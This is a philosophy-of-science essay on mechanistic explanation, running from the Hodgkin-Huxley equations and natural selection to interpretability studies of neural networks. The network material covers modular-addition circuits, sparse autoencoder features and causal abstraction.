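The total current I is the sum of a current that charges the membrane, whose capacitance is C, and currents of potassium, sodium and other ions. Conductance is how easily ions cross the membrane. Each g is the maximum conductance for one of the ionic currents, and each bracket is the force that drives those ions across at voltage V. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1, change with voltage and time, and determine how much of the maximum conductance is in use. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the behaviour of n, m and h to measurements long before anyone had recorded from a single ion channel.

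The Hodgkin-Huxley equations predict the shape of the action potential very well, but Craver (2008), in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, denies that they explain it. He says that Hodgkin and Huxley insisted the model was not an explanation, though other philosophers dispute that reading of them. The model combines laws of physics and chemistry with background conditions, and one can derive features of the action potential from it. If such a derivation were enough for an explanation, this would be an ideal case. Craver concludes that it isn't enough, because explanations describe mechanisms.

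Marcel Weber defends the Hodgkin-Huxley model in a paper in *Where Neuroscience Meets Physics*, a set of papers from 2008. He argues that the model explains because its generalisations still hold under interventions and because changing one part of the system doesn't disturb the generalisations about the others. On this view, it doesn't matter that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted part of the model to data, or even that some of their assumptions about the mechanism were false.

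Levy (2014), in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, argues that the Hodgkin-Huxley model deliberately leaves out molecular details so that it can explain the whole cell's behaviour as the result of many small events. The arithmetic of potassium channels fits this reading closely. Suppose that a channel has four gates, that each is open with probability n independently of the others, and that ions pass only when all four are open. The channel is then open with probability n⁴. If n is 0.74, n⁴ is 0.30, and a membrane with 1,000 such channels has about 300 open. The conductance of the whole membrane rises and falls smoothly, even though each channel is either open or shut.

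If Levy is right, the equations explain why the conductance is smooth, and perhaps why it follows a fourth power. They don't explain why n is 0.74 at one voltage and different at another, since Hodgkin and Huxley took those values from their measurements. Craver's criticism seems correct about the values.

The two sides may also be closer than they were. Siegel and Craver now say that a model that captures how a mechanism's parts are organised is a constitutive explanation, though an incomplete one, even if it omits most details about the parts. By that standard, the question is whether n⁴ represents something in the membrane or merely fits the data. Biologists later found that potassium channels are built from four subunits, which suggests that n⁴ does represent something in the membrane, though m³h matches the sodium channel less closely.

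### Natural selection

Biologists often call natural selection a mechanism of evolution. In 2005, the philosophers Robert Skipper and Roberta Millstein argued that it doesn't fit the definitions of a mechanism given by Machamer and colleagues or by Glennan. Havstad (2011), in *Problems for Natural Selection as a Mechanism*, reports that they found three problems. First, selection lacks the kind of organisation that the definitions require. Second, the definitions fail to capture how one stage of selection produces the next. Third, selection doesn't work regularly enough for Machamer and colleagues' definition, though they thought that Glennan's might allow for this.

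Barros (2008), in *Natural Selection as a Mechanism*, replied with an account of mechanisms that involve chance. Such a mechanism is biased if it produces its result with a probability above one half, and he thinks natural selection meets that condition. He also thinks natural selection works at two levels. In his example, crabs prey on intertidal snails and are better at crushing high-spired shells than low-spired ones. At the individual level, a crab attacks a snail, which survives or doesn't. At the population level, this predation gradually makes low-spired shells more common.

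The arithmetic used for the ion channels also shows a problem with Barros's threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the snails have low-spired shells, and that on average 52 per cent of these survive a season, against 48 per cent of the others. Population geneticists write the expected change in the share p of a type as Δp = p(w − w̄)/w̄, where w is that type's average survival and w̄ is the average over the whole population. The expected change here is 0.5 × 0.02/0.5, or two percentage points. If the snails live and die independently, low-spired shells become more common in about 89 per cent of populations of 1,000 snails, but in only about 43 per cent of populations of 10. (In the rest, they become less common or the shares stay equal.) By Barros's threshold, selection would therefore be a biased mechanism in the large populations but not in the small ones, even though crabs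 and snails interact in the same way in both.

Pérez-González and Luque (2019) raise two other difficulties in *Evolutionary Causes as Mechanisms*. First, population genetics textbooks usually treat selection as deterministic and bring in chance only for finite populations, where they call it genetic drift. On that view, selection accounts for the two percentage points and drift for the scatter around them, though Pérez-González and Luque grant that a deterministic model may be an idealisation. Second, Barros makes populations the parts of his population-level mechanism. A mechanism is supposed to connect a phenomenon to things at a lower level, but here a population in one state simply leads to a population in another.

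Havstad objects that natural selection in general cannot have a mechanism because its cases vary too much, although a particular case, such as crabs crushing snails, can have one. Barros drew diagrams of both levels for the snails, but for natural selection in general he drew only the population level. When Havstad supplies the missing diagram, it contains little more than a source of selective pressure, some things under selection, and the selecting. The diagram fits a person picking black marbles out of a bowl, or a sieve that retains large particles, just as well. She contrasts it with gene expression, where the parts are DNA, RNA and proteins, which biologists can identify without knowing what role they play in the process. She suggests that natural selection is more like respiration. Mammals breathe with lungs, fish with gills and insects with openings called spiracles, and each of these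 has a mechanism, but there is no general mechanism of breathing.

A more radical position is that selection isn't a cause at all. Pérez-González and Luque mention this "statistical view", which Mohan Matthen and André Ariew, and Denis Walsh and colleagues, defended in 2002. On this view, crabs, shells and hunger cause individual snails to live or die, and counting the survivors tells us how the population has changed. Selection causes nothing further. It is a summary of what happened to the individuals, much as an average current summarizes what the channels did.

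Philosophers who explain causation in terms of interventions can dispute the statistical view. If we enlarged the population from 10 snails to 1,000, low-spired shells would become more common in 89 per cent of cases instead of 43 per cent, so population size seems to be a cause of how often this happens. We would only be adding individual births and deaths, as a defender of the statistical view could point out, but an explanation of the 89 per cent still has to mention how many snails there are and how their chances of survival compare. We couldn't learn either from even the most detailed account of one snail's death.

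### When the details make no difference

Havstad objects that Barros's account also fits marbles and sieves. She is right if the aim is to describe a mechanism, but it is less clear that applying widely is a fault in an explanation as such. The formula Np(1 − p) applies to coins and snails as well as to ion channels, yet still helps explain why a membrane's current is steady.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defend explanations of this sort in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). In one of their examples, very different fluids move slowly through a pipe, and each flows fastest in the middle and more slowly near the walls, with speeds that follow the same curve, a parabola. Physicists can reproduce the curve with a lattice gas automaton, a simulation in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to a few simple rules. No real fluid is made of such particles,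 so the model can hardly explain the curve by describing a fluid's parts accurately.

Batterman and Rice argue that the model explains the curve because it belongs to the same universality class as the fluids, which is a set of systems that behave alike on a large scale even though their details differ. Physicists can show that systems belong to one class by renormalisation, in which they repeatedly replace a description with a coarser one and see which details drop out. Batterman and Rice grant that the model and the fluids share some features, such as conserving momentum, but they think we also need to know why those features are necessary and why the other details are irrelevant.

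Marc Lange replied in 2015 that this account makes explanation run in both directions. If the model belongs to the same class as water, then water belongs to the same class as the model, so water's flow should explain the simulation just as the simulation explains the flow. He also thought the account might turn back into one in which the common features provide the explanation. Mark Povich argued in 2018 that renormalisation can't by itself answer Batterman and Rice's questions, and that a minimal model can explain without answering them. In his view, a minimal model explains because it correctly represents the few features on which the pattern depends.

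The ion channels give some support to Lange and Povich. Given N and p, the steadiness of the current doesn't depend on which ions pass through a channel or on the shape of its pore. It does depend heavily on whether the channels are independent, as the correlation of 0.01 showed, and we have to study the channels to establish that. But Batterman and Rice are right that we couldn't learn from a complete description of 1,000 channels which details could change without affecting the result; we need the derivation for that.

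## Mechanisms individuated too finely or too coarsely

Any count of mechanisms across networks depends on a rule for when two of them are of the same type, and one can argue that no such rule keeps the right amount of detail:

1. A mechanism explains a regularity across many networks only if those networks contain mechanisms of the same type.
2. On a fine-grained description, hardly any two networks contain mechanisms of the same type.
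3. A description coarse enough for many networks to share no longer fixes the quantities that make up the regularity.
4. Therefore no mechanism explains a quantitative regularity across networks.

Suppose 100 networks have all learned to add. If we describe each network by its full list of weights, we get 100 different mechanisms. The description "combines two numbers into their sum" fits all 100, but we can't predict from it which sums the networks are most likely to get wrong or how many units they need.

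Premise 1 is close to Franklin-Hall's condition that a model of a regularity must apply to every system that produces its instances. One could reject Premise 1 for some regularities, because an average may be taken over networks that work in different ways. But to explain that average, we would have to list those ways and say how common each is, so we would still need to decide what counts as one way.

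### What counts as one mechanism

Craver (2009) discusses premise 2's side of the problem in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds*. Some philosophers hope that scientists can use mechanisms to sort things into kinds. Scientists should split a supposed kind if it turns out to have two different mechanisms, and lump two supposed kinds together if they have the same mechanism. Craver points out that to follow this advice, scientists must already know when two mechanisms are of the same type. An insect's eye and a mammal's eye both gather light onto cells that respond by signalling to nerve cells. They are one type of mechanism under that description, but two if the description also mentions lenses. Craver concludes that the sorting always depends partly on human conventions.

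Franklin-Hall thinks that mechanists lack standards even for describing a single system. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitter when other neurons' neurotransmitter reaches it. The textbook model cites receptors, ion channels and vesicles. She constructs three rivals, all of them accurate as far as they go:

- One cites a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the binding of neurotransmitter but has no effect on anything later.
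- Another cuts the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- The last describes every atom.

Everyone agrees that the textbook model is better. Franklin-Hall asks how mechanists can explain why, and she finds that they say too little about causes, parts and levels. To exclude the vibration, they need an account of causation, and they either borrow one from other philosophers or leave scientists to judge which activities are productive.

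The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. Craver counts a component as real only if scientists can detect it in several independent ways and manipulate it to change other things, and only if it exists under normal conditions and has stable properties. A quarter of a neuron meets all four requirements. It also passes his test of mutual manipulability, which requires that changing the part can change what the whole does and that activating the whole can change what the part does. Mechanists could say that the right parts are the ones scientists use, but they would then be describing scientific practice without explaining it. The advice to describe a system one level down doesn't help either, since we can't say what is one level down until we know what the components are.

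The quarter-neuron has an obvious counterpart in a language model. We could divide a model with 24 layers into four blocks of six and explain how it completes ABABA by saying that each block passes its result to the next. This is true, and an intervention on any block would change the output, but it is a terrible explanation. (Whether a network's activations have one correct division into features is a dispute of its own.)

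### Relevance and abstraction

Mechanists have a partial answer, which is that only what is relevant to a phenomenon belongs to its mechanism. This rules out the vibrating membrane, which makes no difference to release, but not the quarter-neurons, each of which does. We can use relevance to decide which facts about the neuron matter, but not how to divide the neuron into parts.

For the dilemma about networks, however, knowing which facts matter may be enough. In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue that a mechanistic explanation can leave out the specifics of the parts and keep only the pattern of connections between them, if that pattern accounts for the behaviour. One explanation can then cover many systems built from different materials. Carl Craver and David Kaplan reach a compatible conclusion in *Are More Details Better?* (2020).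 They argue that only relevant details improve an explanation, in reply to critics who had accused mechanists of believing that any extra detail does. They add that a detail is relevant to a particular phenomenon, which we should state as a contrast (why this happened rather than that).

If they are right, premise 3 is too sweeping. A coarse description omits many things, but the quantity we want to explain may not depend on any of them. We have to check this case by case, and the case researchers have studied most closely is modular addition.

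### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a clock face, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, alternates attention heads with layers of ordinary units. Training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network had to generalise to the rest.

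Nothing in the network's design mentions circles, but Nanda and colleagues found that it adds numbers by rotating around one. The procedure has four steps:

1. The network turns each input number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 14, for example, going from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn.
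2. The attention heads and the units after them combine the two points into the point for the sum, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each candidate answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, its largest possible value, when c is the right answer.
4. The network does all this at several frequencies at once and adds up the results. The total is the candidate's score, or logit, and the candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

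The last step is there because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 about 1.4.

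There is good evidence that the network works like this. The sum of cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and a single frequency accounts for most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 units. Nanda and colleagues also trained four more networks with different seeds and intervened on their outputs. When they removed the key frequencies, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, above the 4.7 that random guessing would give. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell.

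All five networks use the same procedure, but with different frequencies:

| Network | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

This is a small example of premise 2. There are 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 distinct frequencies. If a mechanism's type depends partly on its frequencies, these five networks contain five types, and a sixth network would very probably add another.

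We also can't tell from the procedure when a network will learn it. All five networks first memorise the training pairs, which takes each about 1,400 passes through the data, and only much later do well on new pairs, a delay that researchers call grokking. The stages after memorisation come at different times in different networks. Networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs generalise immediately, using the same procedure. Nanda and colleagues can follow the circuit as it forms, but they say they have no way to predict when the change will come.

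### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda's procedure the clock and reported that very similar networks often use a different procedure. They worked with 59 numbers and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give the two inputs equal weight.

The clock has to multiply because the trigonometric identity it uses contains products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Attention can multiply because the weight a head gives to one number can depend on the other. A network with fixed attention can only average the two points, and the average lies inside the circle instead of on it. Zhong and colleagues call the resulting procedure the pizza because it finds which slice the average falls in.

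An ordinary clock face shows how this works. To add 12 and 1, we take the point halfway between them on a straight line, which lies at an angle of 15 degrees from the top. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The halfway point between 10 and 3 also lies at 15 degrees, so their sum is again 1. But 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other, so their halfway point is only 0.26 of the way from the centre to the rim, compared with 0.97 for 12 and 1. When two numbers are exactly opposite, such as 10 and 4, the halfway point is the centre and gives no information about the sum.

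The network doesn't need multiplication to double the angle. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and ordinary units can compute absolute values. The two procedures then give these scores at each frequency:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the halfway point's distance from the centre. It doesn't depend on the candidate answer c, so it shrinks all the scores for a difficult pair, and small errors elsewhere in the network can then change which candidate scores highest. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to 0.03.

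Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the procedures apart. One of these, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score responds to a small change in the first number's point with how it responds to the same change in the second's. A pizza network averages the points first, so it should respond equally to both changes, while a clock network should respond differently to each. Gradient symmetricity was 99 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent in the standard one.

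The other measurement, distance irrelevance, is how much the right answer's score still varies among pairs with the same difference a − b. It is 0 if the difference accounts for all the variation and close to 1 if it accounts for none. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard network, as the formulas predict.

The pizza algorithm's weakness also shows up in its mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network only one of its circles, it got 32.8 per cent of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, because pairs that score low on one circle can score higher on another. For example, pairs that differ by 26 are almost opposite each other on the circle at frequency 17 and get only 0.03 of the full score there, but they get 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34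 at frequency 44. The standard network got every sum right with three circles.

Many networks therefore share a description that still predicts something quantitative. If we know that a network uses the pizza algorithm, and at which frequencies, we can work out which pairs of numbers it performs worse on. Even without the frequencies, we can predict that its performance on a pair depends on the difference between the two numbers and not on their sum.

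Researchers can also partly control which procedure a network learns. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. The learned procedure changed from the pizza to the clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks. Some networks near the threshold may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

The clock-or-pizza classification, however, covers only a minority of the networks that learned the task in these experiments. About 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged their numbers in clean circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper networks. The other arrangements included lines and more complicated curves, which they left for later work.

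### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are both versions of a single, more abstract procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers between 0 and 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

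The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, but 59 and 113 are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar without exact remainders. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart sit next to each other on the circle. A unit tuned to that frequency responds to a stretch of the circle, so its activity indicates that the answer is probably among 20, 28, 36 and their neighbours. Units tuned to another frequency respond to a different group of numbers, and the right answer is the number common to all the groups. This account applies whether the network multiplies or averages.

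McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers and on multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of units without attention), with one to four layers and many training settings. Simple waves fitted the first-layer units very well, and in many of these networks they could replace the units with the fitted waves without losing any accuracy. Nanda and colleagues fitted such units with products of waves, but McCracken and colleagues find that a sum of one wave in a and one in b fits best.

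The abstract account also yields a quantity that the clock and the pizza don't. McCracken and colleagues model a network's score as a sum of m cosines at randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, four frequencies are enough for a margin of one tenth in at least half of all random draws, and six are enough in 95 per cent of them. Nanda's five networks use between three and five. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, a modulus ten times larger needs only about two more frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and perceptrons on moduli of very different sizes, and in all three the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of n.

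We shouldn't read too much into the agreement with Nanda's networks, because it depends on the margin. If the margin must be half the right answer's score instead of a tenth, the formula requires 12 frequencies. The formula also gives a sufficient number of frequencies, which may differ from the number that training produces. It explains why a few frequencies can be enough and how the required number grows, but not why a particular network has four rather than seven.

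A large exception is perceptrons with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (the table that turns each number into a point), which learn every available frequency, or 29 for a modulus of 59. With a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, they learn only a handful. The units are the same kind in both cases, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the number of frequencies drops.

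In a follow-up, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't occur naturally in practice. For every pair of numbers, they plotted the joint input to all the first-layer units that share a frequency. The pairs would form a circle if the network had already added the angles, as a clock should, and a filled disc if it had averaged the points. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples both gave nearly the same disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the first layers of the two designs were again very similar. A perceptron that received the two points side by side, without adding them, gave a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead. But the disc is a flattened version of the torus, so they count all of these as one family.

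Their own measurements complicate the claim. They recomputed gradient symmetricity for the two transformer designs and compared the two distributions using a statistic that is zero when distributions are the same. The statistic was 0.78, more than half the largest distance they found between any two designs. They are right that neither of Zhong's measurements separates the designs in every case, but the designs still differ a good deal on average. They also report that a few first-layer units in the standard transformer respond to the sum of the angles, as a clock's would. Since McCracken and Moisescu-Pareja led both papers, the second isn't an independent check on the first.

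Both sides may be right, because they sort networks by different things. Zhong and colleagues say they identify the pizza algorithm by the pattern in the output scores, not by the circuit that produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues sort by the shape of the activity in the first layer, and two networks can have the same shape there but differ after that layer. The choice of criterion is the conventional element that Craver described, and more measurements of the same kind won't remove it. But predicting which pairs a given network will get wrong doesn't require settling whether there are one or two algorithms.

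### Which grain fixes which quantity

| Grain | Which frequencies a network uses | Which pairs it is likely to get wrong | How many frequencies it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, described with its own frequencies | Recorded, but not explained | Fixed, down to the particular pairs | Counted, but not explained |
| Clock or pizza | Not fixed | Pizza: pairs nearly opposite on the circle. Clock: no dependence on the difference | More than one for a pizza, since each circle fails somewhere |
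| McCracken's abstract algorithm | Not fixed | Not fixed, since it covers both clocks and pizzas | Growth with the logarithm of the modulus, but not the exact number |

This supports Premise 2, since on a fine enough description the networks differ in something that matters to how each one works. It counts against Premise 3, because only the coarsest description in the table explains how the number of frequencies grows. A catalogue of individual networks, however complete, would list the numbers without explaining them. The error pattern is best described at the level of the middle row. It disappears if we group clocks with pizzas, and adding a particular network's frequencies makes it more precise but no more general.

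No shared description fixes which frequencies a network will use, so the first column looks like the best case for premise 3. But this variation is expected, because the frequencies are interchangeable in this task. Multiplying every number by 3, wrapping around at 113, keeps correct sums correct and turns a circle of frequency k into a circle of frequency 3k. Because 113 is prime, some multiplication of this kind turns any frequency into any other. The network starts from random weights that favour no number, and the training pairs are chosen at random, so no frequency should be more likely than another.

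The five networks are consistent with this, though five is a small sample. Between them they use 20 frequencies, an average of four each. If each network had drawn its frequencies at random from the 56, we would expect about 2.8 cases in which two networks share one. There are three (31, 42 and 52). When the modulus is not prime, multiplication can't turn every frequency into every other, so some may be favoured. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained with a modulus of 66 tend to use frequencies that divide 66 evenly.

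So at the coarse grain we can explain the distribution of frequencies over seeds, even though we can't explain the frequencies of any one network. The explanation comes from a symmetry of the task and the training procedure, and it applies equally to clocks and pizzas. A symmetry may also help explain why circles recur at all. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that if a network learns that the order and grouping of the numbers don't affect their sum, its embeddings will form a closed helix, a single loop that winds through many dimensions.

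The right grain therefore depends on the question, as Craver and Kaplan would expect, but it isn't a matter of taste, because experiments can show whether a difference in mechanism affects the answer. Zhong's experiments show that the difference between a clock and a pizza affects which sums a network is likely to get wrong. The same difference has little effect on how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus. Modular addition is an unusually favourable case, because its symmetries are exact and researchers can write down the correct procedure in advance. Networks trained on ordinary text may not share a coarse description that determines anything worth predicting.

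None of the three descriptions determines how often each procedure appears, because that depends on training. Zhong and colleagues propose that the threshold between pizzas and clocks exists because stronger attention makes multiplication easier to learn and wider layers make averaging more useful, but they had to train many networks to check this.

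## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

Researchers who studied modular addition disagreed about how many algorithms there were, but they largely agreed on the parts (numbers, circles and frequencies) because these came from the task. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a language model. If each network still had one correct division into parts, counting mechanisms across networks would be laborious, but the count would have a right answer. Many interpretability researchers hoped that such a division existed, but most of the evidence since 2023 suggests that it doesn't.

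### How a sparse autoencoder divides activations

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that looks for features as directions in a model's activations. It takes the list of activations h at one place in the model and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first line turns h into another list z, usually a much longer one, and the function σ sets most of its entries to zero. The second line computes ĥ, an approximation of h. Each entry of z has its own direction, a column of the matrix W_dec, and ĥ is a constant plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry. Training makes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small while keeping few entries of z nonzero. A common version called TopK keeps only the k largest entries.

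Researchers call an entry together with its direction a latent, and the full set of latents a dictionary. They label a latent by reading the texts on which it is active. For example, they label it "French" if those texts are all in French. Latents may or may not be the features that the model itself uses.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, which determines how fine the decomposition is. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues described a latent that was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text, which the researchers called feature splitting. If larger dictionaries only split the latents of smaller ones, we could arrange all the latents in one tree, like species within genera, and the choice of size would be fairly harmless.

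In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that don't divide further. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 768 activations at each position.

To test for completeness, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether this improved the smaller one's reconstruction of the activations. They compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to improve it, so they carried information it had missed. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these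 was active on the phrase "make sure". The reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size, so these results don't show a size at which a dictionary is complete.

To test whether latents divide further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a first one. It described each latent with about four broader ones. For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. The first autoencoder's larger dictionary probably had an Einstein latent because the pressure for sparsity favors using one latent over four. Larger dictionaries therefore add compounds as well as finer distinctions, and their latents don't fit into one tree.

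The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain something that its parts don't capture. But this gives little support to the idea of canonical units, because it doesn't show which of the two dictionaries, if either, has the right ones. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

### Different seeds, different latents

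Even with the size fixed, an autoencoder's latents depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed that sets those weights. The differences in latents therefore came from the autoencoders, not from the language model.

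They paired the latents of two autoencoders to maximise the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the directions that detect it or the directions that rebuild h, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent. Larger dictionaries for the same model also overlapped less.

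We can't simply dismiss the unshared latents as noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and in an automated check, this description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary was active on fragments inside words, often in languages other than English. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

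Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each, and looked for every latent of one autoencoder in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The proportions varied with the rule that keeps most latents at zero:

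| Type of autoencoder | Average number of active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the share of unstable latents in the TopK version, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents did less damage to both the rebuilt activations and the language model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

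Their explanation for the unstable latents is that several features may share a region of activation space that an autoencoder can divide in more than one way. Suppose, as an invented example, that one autoencoder covers a two-dimensional plane with three latents, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can represent any point in the plane. But each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5. None of the latents recurs at a threshold of 0.7 and all of them recur at 0.5, although both autoencoders cover the same plane in either case.

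Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to one plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 features in almost every run, but those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the researchers found that the subspace spanned by one autoencoder's unstable latents also captured another's well. However, by their measure, the unstable latents use about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and a fixed subspace of that size would capture, on average, 60 per cent of even a random direction's squared length. The artificial data show that shared subspaces can produce unstable latents, but the researchers don't claim that all unstable latents arise this way.

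Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite this result to argue that the choice of unit should be treated as a hypothesis. They think researchers should look for whatever stays the same across seeds, which may be at a different level from the one where they started. This seems like good advice, but we learn much less about what the model represents from a coarser unit, such as a subspace with several hundred dimensions, than from a latent for Supreme Court citations.

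### Matching an algorithm to a network

Latents are at best the parts of a mechanism. Many researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match its variables to parts of the network's internal state so that intervening on a variable has the same effect on the output as intervening on the matching part.

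*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of items. The network has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One algorithm first computes whether the left pair matches (L), then whether the right pair matches (R), and finally whether L and R agree.

Suppose we think certain units in the first layer hold L. We run the network on apple, apple, pear, plum. L is true and R is false, so the answer is no. We then run it on fig, lime, kiwi, kiwi, where L is false, and copy those units' activations into the first run. In the algorithm, L is now false and R is still false, so the answer becomes yes. If the network's answer also changes to yes, the match passes this test. The share of such tests that it passes is its interchange intervention accuracy. This is ordinary patching, except that we use the algorithm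 to predict the effect of each patch.

A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers usually start by applying an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap the coordinates that stand for L and convert the result back into activations. They train the map to make the tests succeed, and they normally allow only rotations and similar linear functions.

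Under causal abstraction, two networks with entirely different weights could contain the same type of mechanism because the same algorithm abstracts both. This seems a good answer to the problem of grain, but it settles how many types there are only if each network matches one algorithm and not its rivals.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that the data and assumptions single out one explanation. They studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to compute XOR. For instance, one can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't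 both true, or check for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

They started from circuits, testing every part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. This gave 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They then started from algorithms, using only two candidates, and searched for groups of units that matched the candidates' variables. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

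The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. With two units per layer, the median network had 38 explanations by the first method and 8 by the second. With five units per layer, the median network had 910,000 by the first method and 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match by the second method.

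These totals probably exaggerate the problem. With only six hidden units to choose from, the 85 circuits must overlap a good deal. XOR is also a simple test, because there are only 16 possible functions of two binary inputs. A more complex behaviour should rule out more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations did fall as functions were added, but only up to four functions.

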